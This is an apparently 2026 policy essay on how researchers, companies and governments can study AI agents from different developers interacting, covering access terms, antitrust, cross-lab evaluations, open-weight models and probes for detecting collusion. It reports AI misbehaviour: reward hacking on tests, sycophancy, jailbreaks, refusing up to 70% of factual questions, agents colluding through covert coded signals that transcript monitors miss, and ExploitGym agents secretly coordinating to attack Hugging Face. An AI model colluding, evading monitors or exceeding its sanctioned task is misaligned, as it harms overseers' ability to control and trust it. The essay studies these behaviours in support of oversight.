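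The proposal has two parts. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The proposal includes both because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has already lost access. A company could keep out impostors by letting a trusted third party, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or by suspending accounts first but giving reasons and hearing appeals.

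Stanford HAI found in 2025 that companies had adopted little of this. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. But the main contracts (Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 and xAI's terms of May 2026) contain no exemption for safety research.

Developers have been more willing to offer researchers money. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provided up to $1,000 in API credit, which would have covered an average developer's share of the five-model study. Anthropic has offered free credit for research on safety and alignment. Longpre and colleagues considered such programmes a poor substitute for independent access, because they reach a limited range of researchers, have too little funding and depend on companies' interests. A developer might support a study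 of why agents misread dates but be less willing to fund one on whether its sales agent fixes prices. Universities can already afford to study short negotiations, so for that work credit is less useful than a promise to leave the researcher's account open.

A mixed study needs that promise from every company whose model takes part. If OpenAI protected researchers and Anthropic did not, a university that studied how a GPT agent behaves when a Claude agent tries to corrupt it could still lose its Anthropic account for setting up the attack. The third-party arrangement that Longpre and colleagues suggested would suit such studies particularly well, because one body could assess a project once for several developers. Each developer would still have to accept its decisions.

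## Could companies or governments run these experiments instead?

A rival's consent would remove most of the contractual obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to let their agents bargain over chairs, and together they would have records of both agents' reasoning, which a university can't get. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models, could run the negotiation on their own platforms. A government institute could ask every developer to take part. Outside researchers may therefore be better placed than any single developer, but not the best placed overall.

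### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

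Each company accessed the other's models, all already on sale, through the public API. The researchers' main advantage was that both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Such filters can spoil a study of collusion or deception. Otherwise, the researchers had little more access than paying customers. Anthropic's team could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because that model did not work with the API the team's tools were built for.

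Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users or praising them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following their system instructions when a user's messages conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more.

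The two companies deserve some credit for this, since developers might be expected to mark their own work generously. But they exchanged results before publishing, to avoid major misunderstandings, and both said they were not aiming for precise comparisons, which are needed to measure a mixing effect. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a scaffold it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts.

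The two companies' models talked to each other, although neither company set out to study their interaction. For its broadest test, Anthropic used an auditing agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 that answers any request, even a harmful one. This agent played the user, invented the surroundings and tried to draw the OpenAI model into misbehaviour. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic used Claude to test the OpenAI model and scored only the conduct of the model under test. None of its auditors ran on another company's model.

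This could also affect the comparison between the companies, because the auditor was closely related to the Claude models under test but not to o3 or GPT-4.1. If models behave differently towards closely related models, part of the measured difference could come from the pairing. Running the same scenarios with an auditor built on an OpenAI model would show whether it did. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions can't show this, because it replayed fixed messages that human testers had developed against particular models.

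Bowman and colleagues expect such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They write that it takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in models that Anthropic's staff do not know well. They think publishing test materials for others to use may scale better. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but wanted more standard scaffolding, and said that independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes were particularly valuable here. Even this exchange had outside help from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, whom Bowman and colleagues thank for facilitating it.

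### Why rivals hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a second exchange, this time under a legally binding agreement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The plan did not cover unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the same story. Rai described the talks as continuing, but two days later *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

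These terms would not have suited a study of bargaining. If the promise not to keep data covered the models' output, the researchers could not publish the transcripts for others to check. A deal between two companies also covers only that pair, so five developers would need ten deals to study every pair, while a university would need only an account with each developer.

Developers may also fear embarrassment. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often they exploit gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google would probably have disputed the method if OpenAI had published those figures, and would have been unlikely to agree to a joint test if it had expected them. Because any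 company can refuse to join, the models that most need testing may be left out.

A company that tests a rival's model reveals the test to that rival. Anthropic's prompts to OpenAI's API, for example, arrive on OpenAI's computers, and a developer that kept such prompts could train its next model to pass the test. A promise not to retain the data solves this problem only if the company running the test believes it.

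Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe similar risks when states work together. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, and joint work can leak sensitive information. Companies face commercial versions of both risks. For example, a method that stops two agents from breaking off a negotiation makes them safer but also easier to sell. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on protocols particularly suitable for cooperation between states. The same may be true for companies, which can agree on how to run a negotiation test without revealing how they train their agents.

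The biggest advantage a joint study could have over outside research is connecting unreleased models. Neither the 2025 exercise nor the 2026 plan included unreleased models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that in 2025 the companies may have feared attention from regulators.

### Is it legal for rivals to cooperate?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead says the legality of a safety collaboration would depend on its details, and argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies from work that would survive a legal challenge.

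One of his hard cases is an agreement to pause development, because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to limit output. A joint bargaining experiment doesn't limit anyone's output, and it looks more like the research ventures covered by the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that Act, courts apply the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff recovers actual damages rather than three times that amount.

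The companies could still get into trouble with regulators after the experiment. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that their agents had fixed the price of chairs. Each company could retrain its own agent. But if they agreed on how both agents should bargain in future, two competitors would be deciding together how their products treat customers, and a regulator might investigate who benefited.

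Felstead describes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and could reissue them with a safe harbour for safety research. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. Congress could also pass a law modelled on a 2015 one that exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust rules.

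The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow one. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies question whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). The Trump administration has dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

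Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach an exemption to defence legislation. Claims Journal describes the senators' proposal as covering information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Price-fixing by agents is not on that list, so the exemption might do little for experiments on collusion.

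A permanent body could replace the ten separate deals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could define a common test for groups of agents from different companies. But its founders would still be judging one another's products, and might find it easiest to agree on tests that all their products pass.

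### A market built by Microsoft

A platform company, which runs a market where agents trade or sells several developers' models, may care less about which model bargains best than about whether customers keep using the platform. For *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and one at Arizona State University built a simulated market to study how agents buy and sell. One of them, Fourney, also co-wrote the maze study.

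Each customer has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. The assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. At first, the assistant does not know which business can fill the order or at what price, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses were restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

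They measured how well each customer did with a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of a complete order, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, V is $30. If an agent buys the meal for $13 from a restaurant with the parking its customer asked for, the utility is $17. If the restaurant has no parking, the utility is −$13. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all customers.

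Bansal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, and ran each experiment five times. When the agents had to do their own searching, the leading closed models did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest business with the right menu but ignored the other requirements. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

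Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the extra searching did not correlate with better results. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so response speed gave businesses 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

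The hotel's purchasing agent might therefore buy chairs from whichever furniture maker answered first. If every seller's agent ran on one model at the same speed, no developer would gain from this. In a market with several companies' models, sellers who chose the fastest model could win orders even if their chairs were worse. This prediction is based on Bansal and colleagues' results, but they didn't test it. They report welfare for one model at a time and compare how well different models shop, but don't measure what happens when a Claude assistant buys from a seller that uses Gemini.

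The software would allow that experiment, since it accepts agents of any design. Microsoft has released it publicly, so a university could give the buyers one company's model and the sellers another's without building a market first. This makes platform companies and outside researchers less clearly rivals, because Microsoft has built the expensive part and anyone with API accounts can do much of the rest.

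A platform company also has a stake in some of what it might find. Microsoft, for example, develops its own models and has a large financial interest in OpenAI. A company that earned a fee on each sale would have little reason to publicise that its customers' agents accept the first offer. It would have more reason to fix a fault that drove customers away, such as agents paying and then receiving the wrong order.

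### What governments can reach

Government institutes are the strongest alternative to outside researchers when an experiment needs unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute gets access through voluntary arrangements with developers. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. In July 2026 the British institute ran tests with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute that works with both companies could connect their agents without either company showing its model to the other.

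An executive order of June 2026 also invited developers to submit advanced models to the American government for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Thirty days is enough for a short negotiation study. Pairing two unreleased models is harder, because the government must have both at once. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each submitted three models a year, each for the full 30 days, at unrelated times. Each company would have a model under review about a quarter of the time, but their reviews would overlap on only about 22 days a year. An institute could more easily pair an unreleased model with another company's released one.

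An institute can have access and still be unlikely to study chair prices. The American order calls for a classified process for assessing advanced models and involves the National Security Agency, so the public may never see some of the results. An institute's comparative advantage is probably in studying security threats, because its staff may have information about them that no university has. It may therefore do better to leave ordinary commerce to outside researchers.

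Governments can also take away access to models. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and that the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A university in the middle of a study with Mythos 5 would have been unable to run its remaining pairings of that model with others. Outside researchers' access to every company's models therefore depends on governments as well as developers.

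Governments are not neutral in every comparison either. An American government institute has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but foreign readers might distrust its findings about how an American agent treats a Chinese one. University groups in several countries could repeat the experiment with released models, and if their results agreed, they would be more persuasive than one government's findings.

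### What outside testers agree to

Developers also invite selected outsiders to test unreleased models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these testers can get early versions of a model and versions with fewer safeguards, and several organisations also get access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI also asks some experts to review its methods, and others to try the model on tasks from their own field. Such access could answer questions that an ordinary API account leaves open, such as whether an agent planned to break its promise about delivery.

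But the testing conditions make it difficult to study how models from different developers interact. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish from these assessments. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, an unreleased model's output is confidential. If an unreleased GPT agent negotiated with Claude through Anthropic's API, the tester would be sending OpenAI's confidential information to a competitor. The tester would need OpenAI's permission, and Anthropic's too if the Claude model were also unreleased.

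Developers are also giving some evaluators much closer access inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October 2026 included barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the people best able to compare two labs' unreleased agents from doing so.

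A university that pays for released models does not need the company's approval to publish. Outside researchers tend to give up some of this independence in return for deeper access, so one cannot argue for using them by assuming that the same people have both.

### How neutral are outside researchers?

An organization that doesn't sell a model isn't necessarily neutral between companies. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the field's independence. One reason, Reuters notes, is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism without being asked.

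Money creates a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, directly or in API credit, although some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Such a rule prevents payment for a favorable result, but assessors may still be influenced by the hope of another contract. University researchers may also accept free credit from the companies they study or, as with the 2026 funding call, money that comes partly from a developer.

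Future jobs are harder to deal with, because nobody can declare a job offer they haven't received yet. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes $100 million pay packages for top researchers as standard at leading labs. Few doctoral students will get one, but many would like to work for a company whose agent they are testing. They could help that company without falsifying anything, by choosing a mild scenario in which hardly any agent fixes prices, or by no longer looking for errors once the results seem acceptable.

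Researchers paid only by Google have a reason to make Gemini look good beside Claude. Those who need accounts with all five developers have less reason to favour any of them, but they may be too lenient towards the whole industry. For example, they could rank the developers' agents fairly but underestimate how often agents collude.

For experiments on short negotiations, researchers can avoid some of these conflicts cheaply if their university refuses free credit and pays the API bill itself. Mixed funding helps with larger projects if no single sponsor can stop publication. Conditions on who does the work can also help. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators of Claude must be independent of Anthropic, which rules out holding its shares or taking its funding. Readers should know that Gray Swan says it pays for its public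 assessments itself and controls their conclusions, but also that it has developed twelve safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

Preregistration protects against selective reporting. Before the first run, the researchers register their pairings, scenarios, number of runs and method of analysis. If the plan lists ten cross-pairings and the paper contains nine, readers can ask what happened to the tenth. The researchers can keep the plan sealed until they have collected the data, so developers don't learn the scenarios in advance. Preregistration does not show whether the scenarios are too gentle, so someone with no connection to the developers should review them before the plan is fixed.

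Publishing the transcripts lets critics check the scoring. A developer that thinks a researcher has misjudged its agent can point to the relevant line, and so can a competitor. Each company has a motive to look for errors that favour its rivals, which is an unusual advantage of studies that cover several developers. No company has the same motive to look for errors that make every agent seem safer, so independent researchers would still need to rescore a sample of the transcripts.

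## How far can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

A university can avoid many of the risks of studying closed models, such as mid-study updates and suspended accounts, by downloading open-weight ones. But the hotel and the furniture maker may well buy agents that run on closed models. If a Llama agent and a Qwen agent fail to agree on a price for four hundred chairs, the hotel learns something useful only if a GPT agent and a Gemini agent would fail for the same reason.

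### What a download adds

Access to a model's weights adds little to many experiments. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Sending prompts and reading the replies was enough for many tests because they measured behaviour. It is also enough for counting how often two agents agree on a price.

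Bucknall and Trager also asked developers to keep old versions of their models available. Researchers who have downloaded a model don't need the developer to do this, because they have their own copy. In 2028, a colleague who doubts the chair prices can rerun the negotiation with the same two models.

The researcher also gets complete logs, which show every instruction, all of the reasoning and the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. If the seller's agent must answer an offer with "accept" or "refuse", a single run gives the probability of "accept", which the researcher would otherwise have to estimate from hundreds of runs. This is less simple if the agent reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

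Researchers can also retrain one agent and leave the other unchanged, for example to see whether the hotel's agent copes with a greedier seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, found that training agents to earn more made them stronger bargainers but less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total gain than the untrained agents had achieved. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data), but they decide which methods to offer and keep the retrained model on their own computers.

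These advantages are smaller when researchers rent an open-weight model from a host instead of running it themselves. The host usually returns text but not the model's internal calculations. It may also compress the model to save money, which can change the model's behaviour. Like a developer, a host can close a researcher's account, but the researcher can then take the same weights to another host.

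### Four models hunt a stag

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four open-weight models in one group: Mixtral-8x22B from Mistral, Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba, Llama-3.3-70B from Meta and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers work at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. They rented all four models from one host, DeepInfra, and randomly assigned them to player positions in each trial.

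Renting made sense because a mixed group needs far more memory than a same-model group. Four copies of Llama can share one set of 70 billion parameters, while the four different models have about 950 billion between them. At one byte per parameter, storing those parameters alone would take at least twelve 80-gigabyte chips.

In the first game, a stag hunt, each player secretly chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each got 10 points. If anyone chose the hare, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. In some trials, each player could broadcast one non-binding word before choosing.

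| Group | Cooperation without communication | With one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four model families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two families, two agents from each | 52.2% | 100% |

In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag". The effect of communication is so large that it is probably real, although Madmoun and Lahlou do not say how many stag-hunt trials they ran.

One cautious model could produce both figures in the first column, even though they seem to show that agents coordinate better with their own kind. Suppose one family always hunts the hare and the other three always hunt the stag. Every group with all four families then fails. Three of the six possible pairs leave out the cautious family. If the researchers used all six pairs equally often, half of the two-family groups would succeed, which is close to 52.2%.

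The payoffs also fit this explanation. Over three rounds, each player would earn 30 points in a successful group and an average of 4.5 in a failed one. The overall average would be 17.25, close to the 17.9 that Madmoun and Lahlou report. None of the models would be responding to who its partners were, and the published prompts do not name the partners. Testing groups of four copies of each model would show whether the explanation is right.

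In a second game, each player received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pot. In one version, the researchers multiplied the pot by four and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned one token to every player, including the contributor. Players could also pay to punish one another. The open models contributed 55% of their tokens without communication and 100% with it.

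Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this version with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and described the pattern as identical. It was identical only with communication, when these models also cooperated fully. Without communication they contributed nothing, even though they had nothing to lose by contributing. A researcher who predicted the closed models' behavior from the open ones would have been right that communication helps but badly wrong about what happens without it.

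The payoffs in this second game are harder to trust. Full contribution for the stated ten rounds would earn each player 800 tokens, but the reported figure is 480, which is what six rounds would earn. In another version, which multiplied the pot by only 1.6, average payoffs fell from 184.4 without communication to 127.5 with it. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that communication exposed cooperative agents to exploitation. But if the runs with communication also lasted six rounds in that version and the others lasted ten, payoffs per round were higher with communication, at 21.3 compared with 18.4. Anyone can check this by rerunning the game, because the weights of all four open models are public.

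Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach the agents to cooperate by having them play simpler games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts. Average payoffs fell by 27.4%, apparently because the lessons led the agents to expect betrayal. This experiment didn't need open weights, since anyone can add a lesson to a closed model's prompt. Training the lesson into the model would be a stronger test, which the researchers leave to later work.

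### Reading both sides of a conversation

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular pattern in those activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss while the models played games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card in poker. In four of five comparisons, the probe's estimate of the hidden fact was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked.

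Suppose the hotel's agent says it expects the furniture maker to go no lower than $95 a chair. A probe of its activations might instead give $80, close to the true limit. The agent would then have failed to use information it already had, which nobody could tell from the transcript.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied probes to whole groups. Four agents sat on a committee that had to choose between two options. In half the runs, some of them had a private channel and secret instructions to push through the worse option. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones and gave each agent a score:

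s = z · d

Here, z is the list of the agent's activations, and d is the direction that best separates the two kinds of agent. One way to combine the scores is to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0 give 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, which suggests two agents are colluding. Scores of 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 give only 0.1.

Activations had their clearest advantage over transcripts in a blackjack game, where one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code they had agreed on in private. Language models that read only the transcripts could not identify the colluding games without help, and Claude Sonnet caught just 11 of 20 even after seeing examples from the committee task. For each of the four open-weight models tested, the best activation-based method had an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC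 is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The method did worse in other tests. In a varied set of tasks that included sabotaging code and manipulating share prices, the best method caught only 38% of collusion with one false alarm allowed per hundred honest runs. The researchers also tested agents that were not told to collude but sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it. Agents did this in 229 of 480 rounds and put the collusion into words in only two. Three of the five methods did no better than chance on these rounds, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

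A later study, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), gives reason for caution about the high scores. The researchers added agents that received the same secret instruction as the colluders but refused it. A probe trained by the published method could not tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.46). The researchers' own probe separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model read. It had mostly detected the instruction to collude rather than the agent's decision to do so.

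A probe could still partly detect the agents' decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents an identical instruction, let each choose whether to follow it, and trained the probe to predict their choices. It had an AUROC of 0.73 even without the instruction. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, so it is not yet a reliable detector. But transcripts would often have been no help, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote.

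The researchers also ran two experiments that are impossible through an ordinary API. In the first, they replaced some of the committee's agents with copies of Qwen3-14B that they had trained on colluders' replies, and gave these copies no instruction to collude. In a pilot, the retrained agents voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while the original model in the same seats never did. In the main test, the probe that had mostly detected instructions still picked out the retrained agents (AUROC 0.995). In the second experiment, the researchers erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. This reduced the share of runs in which collusion succeeded from 41% to 26%, and erasing a random direction had no such effect.

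However, these probes have not yet been shown to work in mixed groups. The agents in each of Mohsin and Rahman's groups shared a base model, and Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model. Llama and Qwen encode information differently in their activations, so a direction found in one has no meaning in the other, and methods that compare agents' activations directly would not work. Someone studying a mixed group would need a probe for each model and a common scale for the scores, such as the number of standard deviations above that model's average score when it is honest.

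Open weights also help developers. Anthropic could have Claude negotiate with a downloaded Qwen agent and record the activations of both. A university can do this only when both models are open.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. One of its earlier estimates was three months. Newer figures for particular skills are higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

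The true lag may be longer than four months. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that hosts may have degraded some of the open models, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60. A researcher who replaced Fable 5 with GLM-5.2 would be using a model that scored nine points lower.

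The gap is even wider for research on activations. The four-month figure applies to the most capable open models, which are often too large for a university to run while recording their activations, so these researchers usually study smaller ones. Sobotka and colleagues chose models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and Mohsin and Rahman mostly used one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, which appears in two of the three activation studies, came out in July 2024.

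An open model with the same benchmark score as a closed one could still be a poor substitute, because conduct may not improve over time as ability tends to. In the maze study, for example, Google's most capable model was not always the best partner among Google's models. An open model may solve the problems that closed models solved four months ago, but there is no reason to expect it to fix prices as often as they did.

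Developers may also train a closed model to work with their own tools and scaffold. A fair comparison requires running all the models in the same plain scaffold, where the closed model may behave differently than it does in the product the hotel buys.

Open and closed models also differ in their safeguards. A downloaded model runs without a developer's external filters, though the researcher can add some, and anyone can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. Open models may therefore be useful for finding out what agents would do without filters, but tests on them would probably overstate how often customers' agents behave that way.

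### When the strongest models are off the market

Outside researchers cannot always buy access to the strongest closed models. The American restrictions of June 2026, for example, might have cut a study off from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A study of agents from five developers would then have kept only three of its ten pairings between different developers.

All seven missing pairings would involve one of the strongest models. If stronger agents are better at hiding collusion, the remaining three pairings would make the market look safer than it is. Researchers with special access could test the missing pairings, but those without it could not repeat the work.

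Instead of a frontier model, outside researchers could use an older model from the same developer or an open-weight one. The older model is better for questions about Anthropic's agents specifically, because it is more likely to share their training and safeguards. The open-weight model is better for questions about how one agent influences another, because researchers can look inside it and change it. In either case, the study would not be of frontier models, and the paper's title should not claim that it is.

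### What the licences allow

Open-weight licences usually restrict research less than the terms for closed models do, but they vary. The table compares the licences of some of the models in these studies.

| Licence | Models | Training another model on the output | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, gpt-oss, Mixtral-8x22B | No restriction | Keep the notices and mark changed files when sharing |
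| Llama 3.3 Community License | Llama-3.3-70B | Allowed, but if others can use the new model, its name must begin with "Llama" | Follow Meta's use policy; the largest companies need permission |
| MIT | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | No restriction | Keep the notice when sharing |

OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers train the price-fixing detector but not distribute it. A university that trained the detector only on transcripts from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 could publish it for others to check. If the university added transcripts from Claude or GPT, Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms would also apply.

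Licence terms can differ between releases from the same company. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B under its own licence, with conditions for very large companies, but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek restricted the use of the first DeepSeek-V3 release, then dropped those restrictions for the March 2025 version. Researchers should save a copy of the licence along with the weights.

Meta's licence favours outsiders over some rivals. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, such as Google, needs Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse. But Google can use models released under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences as freely as any university can, and it has far more computers to run them on. Outsiders therefore have no advantage in access for experiments that use only those models.

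### Testing a substitute

Before relying on open models, researchers should check that they reproduce a result from closed ones. Suppose that giving two closed sellers' agents a private channel raises the rate of price-fixing by 30 percentage points. The researchers run the same scenarios with open models, with and without the channel, and compare the two increases:

D = (open with channel − open without) − (closed with channel − closed without)

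They should decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate, for example 10 percentage points. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small study would often fail to find one. They have to show that D lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With m independent runs in each of the four conditions, the variance of D is at most 4 × 0.25/m = 1/m. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two increases are truly equal, with a 5% error rate at each limit, they need

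m = (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 856

runs per condition. The 1,712 runs with closed models would cost about $1,780 at the earlier price of $1.04 each.

Madmoun and Lahlou ran one version of the token game with both open models and OpenAI's. Communication raised contributions by 45 percentage points among the open models and by 100 among OpenAI's. The open models are therefore an acceptable substitute for testing whether communication helps, but not for measuring how much it helps.

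If the open models do pass, the researchers can run experiments they couldn't run on closed ones, such as retraining one seller or erasing a pattern from its activations. They might find that price-fixing falls when the agent stops expecting its partner to keep a promise. Closed models may still fix prices for a different reason, so the researchers should turn the finding into a prediction they can check through an API. They could tell the closed agents that their partner has broken such agreements before. If price-fixing falls by about as much as it does when they tell the open agents the same thing, the explanation probably holds for both. If it doesn't fall, the explanation applies only to the open models.

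## What do developers see of agents at work that outsiders do not?

Developers have evidence about agents at work that universities lack. They hold records of how customers use their agents, they know how they trained each model, and they run unreleased models in groups far larger than most academics could afford. An outside experiment may test a situation that never comes up at work, even if its result holds for both open and closed models. If the worst behaviour appears only in settings that developers can see, outsiders could run a flawless experiment on agents negotiating over a chair a thousand times and never observe it.

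Seeing agents in use can help developers decide what to test. Anthropic designed its experiment with three agents, which sabotaged one another's work, after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment. An outsider with an API account could have set up something close to it, but would have had to guess that it was worth doing.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

The best evidence for the developers' side comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, and intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged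 more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

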